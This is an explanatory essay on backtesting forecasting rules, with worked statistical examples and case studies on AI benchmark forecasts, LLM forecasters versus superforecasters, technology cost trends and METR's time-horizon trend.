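People who would keep a forecasting rule, revise it continuously or monitor it disagree first about whether past data can show that it should be kept. A long record is the main argument for keeping a rule. After a structural break, though, most of that record describes conditions that no longer exist, and there may be too few errors since the break to judge by. Rossi notes that oil prices helped predict share prices in the 1970s but later stopped doing so, and that investors can destroy a pattern by trading on it. A good record is therefore weaker evidence for a rule about markets than for one about rivers, which don't respond to forecasts.

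They also disagree about whether trends last. Someone who extrapolates expects the recent rate of change to continue until the errors show otherwise, while someone who revises continuously wants to act on reasons for a slowdown before the slowdown appears in the data. Waiting for errors does little harm when observations arrive daily, but the council's monitor needs about eight observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which would take about eight years with annual data.

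The remaining dispute is whether thresholds keep separating cases. EuroSCORE kept ranking patients well for a decade, which favours keeping an indicator and adjusting the probabilities, but its patients continued to differ from one another. If an indicator rises for everyone, as the computing power used to train AI models has, all new cases may exceed the threshold, and the rule would give the same forecast for all of them. A monitor can detect this failure before any of the forecasts resolve by counting the cases on each side of the threshold.

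## How to test a rule on past data

Judging a rule with a monitor can take years, because the monitor uses only forecasts made after someone sets it up. A backtest is quicker because it applies the rule to past dates, using only what was known then, and scores it on what followed. But the tester already knows what followed, and this knowledge can easily influence the wording of the rule, the data or the choice of cases.

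### Setting up a fair comparison

The tester begins by writing the rule down in enough detail for a stranger to apply and score it. For example, "Bridges that pass their inspection usually open on time" is too vague, but it could be rewritten as "A bridge has a 60% chance of opening by the date in its building contract if it passes its first safety inspection, and a 20% chance if it fails."

The tester should also fix the forecast dates before seeing any scores. These dates matter most when the rule is compared with a person who continuously revises her forecasts. A planner's forecast made the day before the opening would beat almost any rule, because she could inspect the bridge. A fair test compares her forecast with the rule's on the same day, say three months before the contract date. A tester who uses several lead times should report the results for each separately.

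Each forecast must use the data as published at the time, because later revisions can change the result, as the CDC's revisions did in the flu study.

The tester then works through the past one date at a time. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes the usual routine in macroeconomics, which is to fit the model on data up to one date, forecast, move the date forward by one period and repeat. A refitted rule also needs a window, the span of past data used for each fit. An expanding window uses all the data up to the forecast date, which gives the most precise estimates if the relationship being estimated hasn't changed. A rolling window uses only the most recent data, such as the last ten years, so it recovers faster from a structural break but gives noisier estimates. Trying both and reporting only the better result biases the test in the rule's favour. A frozen rule needs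 no window, but its test has to start after the period used to set its numbers.

Human forecasters cannot make new forecasts as of past dates in this way. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, points out in *Backtesting with LLMs* that a trader cannot say what he would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote. To compare a rule with human reforecasting, a tester needs forecasts recorded at the time, such as tournament archives or market prices.

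### Paired differences and the Diebold-Mariano test

Suppose we compare the bridge rule's forecasts with those of a planner who also reads each contractor's accounts. The table shows 100 invented bridges. The last column is the rule's average Brier score minus the planner's.

| Inspection | Accounts | Bridges | Opened on time | Rule | Planner | Planner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Sound | 30 | 24 | 60% | 80% | 0.0400 |
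| Passed | Weak | 20 | 6 | 60% | 30% | 0.0900 |
| Failed | Sound | 20 | 7 | 20% | 35% | 0.0225 |
| Failed | Weak | 30 | 3 | 20% | 10% | 0.0100 |
| All | | 100 | 40 | | | 0.0375 |

The rule scores 0.200 and the planner 0.1625. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether luck could explain her lead of 0.0375. For a bridge that passed, had sound accounts and opened on time, the difference in squared error is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in her favour. For a similar bridge that opened late, it is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The 100 differences have a standard deviation of 0.171, so their average has a standard error of 0.171 / √100 = 0.0171, and the test statistic is 0.0375 / 0.0171 = 2.2. This exceeds 1.96, the usual cut-off at the 5% level.

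Scoring both forecasters on the same bridges keeps the bridges that surprise everyone from obscuring the difference between the rule and the planner. If the tester had scored the rule on these bridges and the planner on 100 others, with the same results, the standard error would have been 0.029 and the ratio only 1.3.

This calculation is valid only if the differences are independent, and those from overlapping forecasts are not. Suppose a rule forecasts every month whether a bank will fail in the next twelve months. Neighbouring forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, so one failure counts as an event in twelve forecasts. If each month contributes independently to the differences, 120 monthly forecasts carry about as much information as ten yearly ones, and the true standard error is √12, or about 3.5, times the calculated one. The full Diebold-Mariano test allows for this by adding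 the correlations between neighbouring differences to the variance, but ten years of data are too few to estimate those correlations reliably. Keeping one forecast a year discards some information but makes the uncertainty obvious.

### Whether the update adds information

A better score is not the only reason to want a second forecast. The tester can also ask whether the updated forecast is any use to someone who already knows the rule's answer. This takes a regression with both forecasts in it:

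log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the rule's forecast + c × log-odds of the updated forecast

If *c* is zero, the update adds nothing to the rule. If *b* is zero, anyone with the updated forecast can ignore the rule. If both are positive, a combination of the two beats either alone. For the 100 bridges, *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, because the planner has already used the inspection result and weighed it correctly. The evidence that she adds information is far stronger than the evidence that she scores better. If her forecasts added no information, an improvement in the regression as large as this one would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

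The two tests can also disagree. Suppose the planner is optimistic and quadruples the odds on every bridge, so that her 80% becomes 94% and her 10% becomes 31%. Her Brier score rises to 0.226, which is worse than the rule's. But *c* is still 1, because she separates the bridges as well as before, and the intercept *a* corrects for her optimism. A manager who saw only the Brier scores would discard her forecasts when he should recalibrate them. Conversely, a rival who copies the rule ties with it on the Brier score but adds nothing to it.

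### Six ways to forecast an AI benchmark

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a backtest of this kind on the progress of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They wanted to predict the best score that any model would reach by a given date on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing such models.

Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. The two direct methods fit an S-shaped curve from that input to the benchmark score. The four indirect methods first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then fit the S-curve from ability to score. One measure of ability is a common factor, calculated from the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others. The other is Elo, a rating from a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

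Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They used an expanding window with three splits, fitting each method on the first group, then the first two, then the first three, and testing it each time on the next group. When they tested the common factor as a predictor, they left the target benchmark out of it and used only data available by that point. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

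| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Via Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Via the common factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The release date did best when combined with a measure of ability. But few models in each split were leaders when they came out, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy. In a separate test on all the models, Elo predicted scores better than compute did (an error of 0.080 against 0.102), so it seems odd that predicting Elo from compute, and then scores from Elo, gave the worst forecasts. With so little data, a difference such as 0.082 against 0.095 is weak grounds for preferring one method to another.

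The backtest also compares the six methods only with one another. Including a baseline that predicted no change in the best score would have shown how much accuracy the trend lines add. Some test periods were as short as two months, but the researchers went on to forecast most of a year ahead.

Those forecasts were based on release date and Elo, which are public for nearly all leading models. They covered three benchmarks on which a model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs to fix, Cybench consists of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 equals a human expert's. The simple set-up gives every model the same basic tools, while the best set-up is whichever one had produced the highest public score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple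 set-up and 62% with the best one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date of reaching 90%, or expert level on RE-Bench | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

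The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best set-up. The interval for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, so hardly any outcome could have counted against that forecast.

On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the forecast for elaborate set-ups. This was about the best published result at the start of 2026. The benchmark's maintainers, who run every model with the same minimal tools, measured about 74% for the same model, roughly 20 points above the forecast of 54% for the simple set-up, though their tools differ from that set-up in detail. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the 54% might be too low, because they fitted their curves mostly to models built before developers began training them to reason at length. The gap between the two conditions was about seven points, compared with the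 33 implied by the forecasts, so newer models evidently needed much less help from elaborate set-ups.

Faults in the benchmark make the other miss harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, yet the forecasters' curve levelled off at 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The 87% forecast may have been wrong about the models, the benchmark, or both.

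### How little a few events can prove

Suppose a rule for predicting banking crises has an AUC of 0.75 over 68 years, of which 8 had a crisis and 60 did not. A standard formula, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, estimates how far chance could have moved that figure. With AUC written as *A*, *m* events and *n* non-events,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

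where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, so the variance is (0.19 + 0.26 + 4.74) / 480 = 0.0108 and the standard error is 0.10. The 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.95. The rule could be barely better than tossing a coin or close to perfect.

Adding quiet years would hardly reduce the standard error, which is still 0.10 with 8 crises and 600 quiet years. Halving it to 0.05 takes about 35 crises and 260 quiet years. A tester who cannot wait that long can add crises from other countries, provided the rule was meant to apply there and the same shock did not cause all the crises.

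Even this interval is valid only if the tester chose the rule before looking at the 68 years. Suppose economists propose 100 indicators, each unrelated to crises and to the others. In a sample this size, their AUCs would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the best would be expected to reach about 0.77. Textbooks would then include that indicator and leave out the other 99. This can happen without cheating or even a deliberate search. A rule often becomes well known because it fitted some memorable events, so those events can't also serve as evidence for it.

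The cleanest remedy is to score a rule only on cases that came after its publication, though this often leaves very few. If the tester knows how many candidate rules people tried, dividing the 5% error rate by that number gives a stricter cut-off. With 100 candidates and 8 crises, a rule would need an AUC of about 0.86 to pass. Usually, though, nobody knows how many rules people tried and forgot. FutureSearch notes that trading strategies that profited in backtests rarely stay profitable, partly because of this kind of overfitting.

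### Forecasters that may have seen the outcome

A language model is harder to backtest than a formula because its training data may include the outcome. Researchers often just tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. In one example from Eliseev and Seleznev, Kimi K2 was told that the date was 15 May 2005 and the US central bank's interest rate was 3.0%, then asked to forecast the rate a year later without using any other knowledge about the world after May 2002. It forecast 5.0%, citing the rate rises of the 1990s. The actual rate in May 2006 was 5.0%. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model reasoned well or remembered the outcome.

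Their first fake date test compares two versions of the prompt. Both contain the same economic figures and the same 2002 cut-off, but the second moves the pretended date of the forecast far beyond the model's release, so the training data can't include what happened then. If the model was following the cut-off instruction, its answers to both versions should have the same distribution. The second test moves the cut-off up to the forecast date to check for a subtler problem. The training data contains a great deal of background about the years it covers, such as policy debates, and the model will lack that background when it forecasts the real future.

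None of the models Eliseev and Seleznev tried passed either test. They conclude that failing casts serious doubt on a backtest, but passing doesn't guarantee that it's clean. Failing also doesn't prove that a model relied on memory. A careful forecaster whose knowledge stopped in 2002 might reasonably be less sure how the central bank would behave decades later than in 2005, and this would also change the distribution of answers.

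Testers can avoid the problem by asking only about events later than the model's training data. For current models that leaves a period of months, so longer backtests require older, weaker models. But a good forecaster also searches the web, where the outcome may be on the first page of results. Limiting a search engine to pages dated before the forecast is not enough, according to FutureSearch, because people update old pages, and later events affect which results appear and what their snippets contain. The company instead saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question while the outcome is still unknown.

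*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes an archive that doesn't require such planning. Its benchmark, FABench, contains 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. Models can search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, as well as live web pages screened by a second AI model. The screening model checks only whether the text was public by 1 July. It isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favour pages that support the correct answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers repeated the screening more carefully on 3,087 pages, only 14 of those that had passed revealed later information.

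Comparing forecasts made with and without web pages gives an estimate of how much any remaining leaks mattered. Without research, GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.209. Its score improved to 0.180 with the archive alone, which contains nothing captured after the forecast date, and to 0.173 with screened web pages added. Across the eight models, the archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement, so leaks from the web can explain only a small part of it.

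FABench also offers some direct evidence on revising forecasts when news arrives. Wang and colleagues compared the models' average score on each question with that of a constant 50% forecast. With research, the models went from worse to better than this baseline on 41 questions and from better to worse on 11. They were worse on another 76 with or without research. In the improvements that the researchers traced, the models had been extrapolating a trend and switched to evidence such as a central bank's split vote. On the questions that research made worse, several models trusted a specific rumour over a newer official statement.

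Choosing the questions after the event can bias a backtest even if no page reveals the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a rival benchmark that kept only questions on which Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, which makes reading Reddit look like a good strategy. They acknowledge that they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of their own questions.

The same caution applies to *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 models forecast 230 events at the same series of past dates. With research tools, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools it stayed flat, as a frozen forecast's would. (These scores add up the errors over several possible outcomes, so they are higher than the ones above.) But the study favoured dates with large market price moves and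 plentiful news, and it dropped events whose prices had hardly changed. The result is good evidence that revising helps when something has happened, though it probably overstates the benefit on an ordinary day.

### Superforecasters frozen in 2024

Backtest design heavily affects whether AI systems appear to have caught up with the best human forecasters. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

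In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above them on market questions. FRI gives a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. It also acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation linking those answers to current ones grows less reliable over time.

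Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied on their behalf in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single snapshot in July 2024. The human forecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really data questions, and that the systems may be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

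Good Judgment's own evidence is thin. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would still have a Brier score of just 0.006, barely worse than the superforecasters' 0. The company also chose the example itself.

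In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores from the published data. The 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. The AI systems answered up to 3,076 market questions from other rounds, none of which were the same as the superforecasters' questions. To make the scores comparable, FRI subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. On this measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220.

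The margins that Dominus reports imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each figure and 0.012 for the difference between them. The gap of 0.0047 is far too small to detect. It would have to be about 0.024, more than either forecaster's lead over the market, to be significant at the 5% level. "Statistically indistinguishable" is therefore accurate, but mostly because there are so few human answers.

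Subtracting the market's error seems to correct for differences in question difficulty. Dominus found that adjusting for the mix of easy and hard questions changed the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. But subtracting the market's error can't correct for changes in the markets themselves. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems face a tougher comparison than the superforecasters did.

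The complaint about copying also applies to the superforecasters, who saw a market price with each question. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found 442 significantly less accurate than that price. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each is significantly more accurate than the price when tested alone. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a self-published preprint, Vaticinus Research (2026) directly tested how much information forecasts add to the market price. It found that leading language models add almost none and that superforecasters add much more. The superforecaster result again relies on the 2024 round, and Vaticinus Research calls the coefficient from the standard regression too noisy for ranking forecasters.

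Metaculus avoids most of these problems by having a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, in the same season. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means a tie. The ten best bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season (p = 0.935). The professionals have been ahead every time, but their lead in the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, because it needs no adjustment for different questions or a two-year gap.

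FRI has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects another single snapshot to become outdated like the last one, and wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts. That would also provide missing evidence on how much people gain by revising. The superforecasters in the 2024 round answered each market question once, and Metaculus scores its two teams on their forecasts at a single moment, as *AI forecasting in 2026* explains, so neither comparison measures that gain.

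## Whether trend extrapolation still predicts technology and AI capability

Many products get cheaper by a roughly steady percentage each year, and their prices are the longest record for testing trend extrapolation. A researcher with twenty years of prices can check how well the trend rule would have done in each year.

### Fifty-three falling costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their forecasting rule starts from the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing at the average percentage rate of the last few years. If a product cost £100 five years ago and costs £60 now, the rule forecasts £36 in five years.

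One extrapolation rule treats a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. On a logarithmic scale, each year's cost equals the previous year's plus a steady change and a random shock whose effect is permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the rule raises its forecast for every later year. A line fitted through the whole record would instead imply that the price will return to its old path. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for near-term forecasts.

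They refitted the rule at every possible past date, using the latest five yearly changes, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the lead time in years and *m* is the number of yearly changes used. The unit is the estimated variance of the yearly changes. The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the slope, which takes the forecast further off course every year. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the variance as well. Taking square roots gives the typical error, measured in ordinary yearly fluctuations.

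| Lead time | Slope from 5 yearly changes | Slope from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The actual errors grew with lead time in much this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks in neighbouring years that push in the same direction, and added one parameter to allow for this. The corrected formula fits the errors well at almost every lead time, although they chose the parameter's value to match those errors. At lead times beyond about 11 years, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than the rule forecast.

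Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The corrected formula gave a 5% chance that they would cost at least that much in 2030. For 2023, it implies a median price of about $0.30 per watt, with a 95% range from $0.07 to $1.25. That range may reflect the real uncertainty, but it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to build a factory.

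The 6,391 forecasts also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Forecasts for the same technology overlap, so their errors are not independent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) makes this point about the same procedure. Chemicals account for 39 of the 53 technologies, and the chemical data stop abruptly because they come from a book published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's entire record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster halfway through that record could not have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity. Costs that had been falling were most likely to stall or reverse in technologies like these, so leaving them out makes trends look more durable.

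Farmer and Lafond measured the size of the errors but did not calculate hit rates or AUC. Their estimates do show that technologies differ enough for the rule to distinguish between them. For example, applying the corrected formula to their estimates for four technologies gives very different answers to whether each will cost less than half as much in ten years.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Chance of costing less than half in ten years |
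|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% | over 99.9% |
| Solar panels | −10% | 66% |
| Primary aluminium | −2% | 10% |
| Milk (US) | −2% | under 0.1% |

Aluminium has a better chance than milk because its cost fluctuates more. A no-change forecast would give all four the same answer, so any discrimination here comes from extrapolating the trend. But the estimates use each technology's whole record, so the table illustrates how much the rule's answers can differ and is not a backtest.

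### Trends against energy experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested trend rules against expert forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies. Some of the rules extrapolated cost over time. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The researchers compared the costs observed in 2019 with forecasts made at various times in the previous ten years.

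Actual 2019 costs fell within the rules' ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges, and the rules' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from an institute where one of them works. They had few technologies to compare, and some of the experts' ranges included the actual cost. Experts also tend to give narrower ranges, at least for 2030, and a narrower range is less likely to include the actual cost. The result therefore mainly shows that the experts were overconfident, which is a failure of calibration.

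Both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five errors largely share one cause. For onshore wind, for example, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that each doubling of capacity had recently cut costs by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-run rate. Most of the experts the laboratory surveyed in 2015 had not expected such a fast decline, and a rule fitted to the long-run record would not have predicted it either.

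Experts have also been too optimistic about some technologies. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond, even though experts expected too little of wind. Extrapolating each technology's past costs would at least have ranked the two correctly, since nuclear electricity was getting more expensive while wind turbines were getting cheaper.

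Anyone who uses Wright's law to forecast costs must first forecast production. The backtest in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* assumes that future production is known, so a real forecaster would have made larger errors.

### METR's time horizon

The most closely watched trend in AI is the growth in METR's time horizon, which is partly why the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in 2026. To estimate a model's horizon, METR gives the model tasks that take skilled humans anywhere from a second to many hours, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that horizons double at regular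 intervals.

METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled every 207 days. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated 89 days for models released since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days later, has one of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast for Opus 4.6, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 |
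|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 89 days | 14.8 hours | 9.4 hours |

In the middle column, the older slope gives a forecast below the interval, while the newer one comes close to 12 hours. But METR fitted the newer, 89-day slope to models released up to the end of 2025, so the fit already included data from most of the forecast period. Only the last 73 days, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, provide a real test. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table, both slopes give forecasts inside the interval, so the new measurement doesn't show which is more accurate.

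The comparison does count as evidence against the 207-day trend, because METR published that trend before most of these models existed. Someone who adopted it in early 2025 and kept it unchanged would have underestimated the leading model a year later by nearly a factor of four. METR also corrected its estimates in March 2026, which lowered those of recent models by up to 20%. A forecast based on the January figures may therefore be slightly too high to compare with the later measurement, but the correction is far too small to make the 207-day trend accurate.

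### Epoch's index and the choice of window

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and choose the values that best reproduce the scores:

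score = S-curve of [slope × (capability − difficulty)]

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fit the scores without using release dates, so they did not assume the steady rise they found in the leading models' capability over time.

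They found a break in that rise in April 2024, when the yearly gain almost doubled, from 0.352 to 0.689 on their scale. On the rescaled index that Epoch publishes, the gain went from about 8 points a year to about 15. The best model in December 2025 scored 154.7. Extending the trend from that score to 3 September 2026 gives about 160.5 at the earlier rate and about 165.6 at the later one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out that day, scored 167.

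This is a cleaner test than the one on METR's data, because Epoch estimated the later slope from results up to December 2025 and the outcome came nine months afterwards. The later slope's forecast was 1.4 points too low, and the earlier slope's was 6.5 points too low. However, the test has only one outcome. Epoch also re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, which can move old scores by a few tenths of a point, too little to change the comparison.

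The shorter window did better for AI. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for technology costs, where errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window to 16 yearly changes. The results differ because the slope for AI had recently changed. With a window split evenly between the periods before and after the change, a forecaster would estimate Epoch's slope at about 11.5 points a year. That forecast would be 3.5 points too low after one year and 7 points too low after two.

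A forecaster cannot simply start the window at the break, because breaks are hard to recognise when they happen. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their own index from September 2024, just before OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length, and the forecast fell slightly short of the next year's progress. They also tested their method of detecting breaks on simulated histories. Under realistic conditions, it took two or three months to detect a doubling in the rate of progress, but it also detected accelerations in 38% of the histories that contained none. A forecaster who shortened the window at every such signal would often discard good data.

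Choosing the windows in advance and publishing a forecast from each is safer than publishing only the best-fitting window, which hides the choice from readers. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, comes close to this approach. Its central forecast extends the growth in payload since 2010, around the time a statistical test finds a break, and reaches about $300 per kilogram in 2040, compared with $3,800 today. The study also includes a cautious scenario based on the last 30 years and an optimistic one based on the last 10, so readers in 2040 will be able to see which window was right.

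### Cotra's forecast and the limits of METR's tasks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent acceleration continued. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

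After the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours, close to the 120 or so that the 89-day slope had implied in January when extended from Opus 4.5 to the end of the year. If her new guess is right, the refitted trend was more accurate than her first forecast.

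It may be impossible to find out whether she was right. METR's suite contained only 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a later model had an estimated horizon of 50 hours and an interval proportionally as wide as Opus 4.6's, the interval would run from about 22 to 275 hours and include both the January median and the revised forecast.

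In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that estimates above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. It described the estimates it published in June as not robust. By early October, no horizon had appeared for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the leading models of the following months. The trend may not have slowed, but METR can no longer confirm that with this measure.

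Longer tasks would only partly help, because the unit becomes less clear. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can divide a month-long project. If AI agents learn to divide work this way, a model that handles 80-hour tasks may be able to keep making progress on projects of almost any size. Its time horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, could then jump without a comparable jump in ability. A colleague of hers has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would take. If METR adopted a measure like that, forecasts in the old unit could no longer be scored.

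### Curves that agree about the past

Even with accurate measurements, forecasters would still have to choose which curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fits four curves to METR's results. On a logarithmic scale, the linear curve has a constant doubling time, the quadratic has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, the power law can have either, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fit about equally well, with nearly identical calibration, but imply very different dates for future milestones.

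| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | 95% interval | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never |

The intervals assume that the chosen shape is correct, so the real uncertainty is wider than any one of them. The fit scores come from predicting each result from all the others, including later ones, so they measure how well a curve fills gaps in the record, which is much easier than extending it. A fairer comparison would fit all four curves to data up to early 2025 and score them on the following year. Similar disagreements arise outside AI. *The structure of technological learning* finds that equally defensible models of electrolyser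 costs give materially different forecasts even when they share a learning rate.

The reanalysis also claimed that METR greatly overstates the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hardest ones lower the success rate on a randomly chosen task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes, while the reanalysis estimated 0.8 minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the curve already reflects most of this variation. The author then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes only tasks of typical difficulty.

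A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter. He suspected the difference came from the human times. By his account, METR had estimated the times for all but about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, and where a task had both an estimated and a measured time, as few as 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis treats both kinds of time as equally reliable, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. He was surprised that critics had paid so little attention to this weakness, which matters more as the tasks get longer.

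A measure that depends on so few long tasks is also open to gaming. METR tests mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a developer could lengthen a model's measured horizon by training it on similar problems, without improving it much at other work. Ho and colleagues found some evidence of such specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Cotra gives evidence from outside the suite that makes gaming an unlikely explanation for the whole trend. Agents had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, each of which would have taken a human weeks or months. Both are software projects, so they do not show that the trend extends to other kinds of work.

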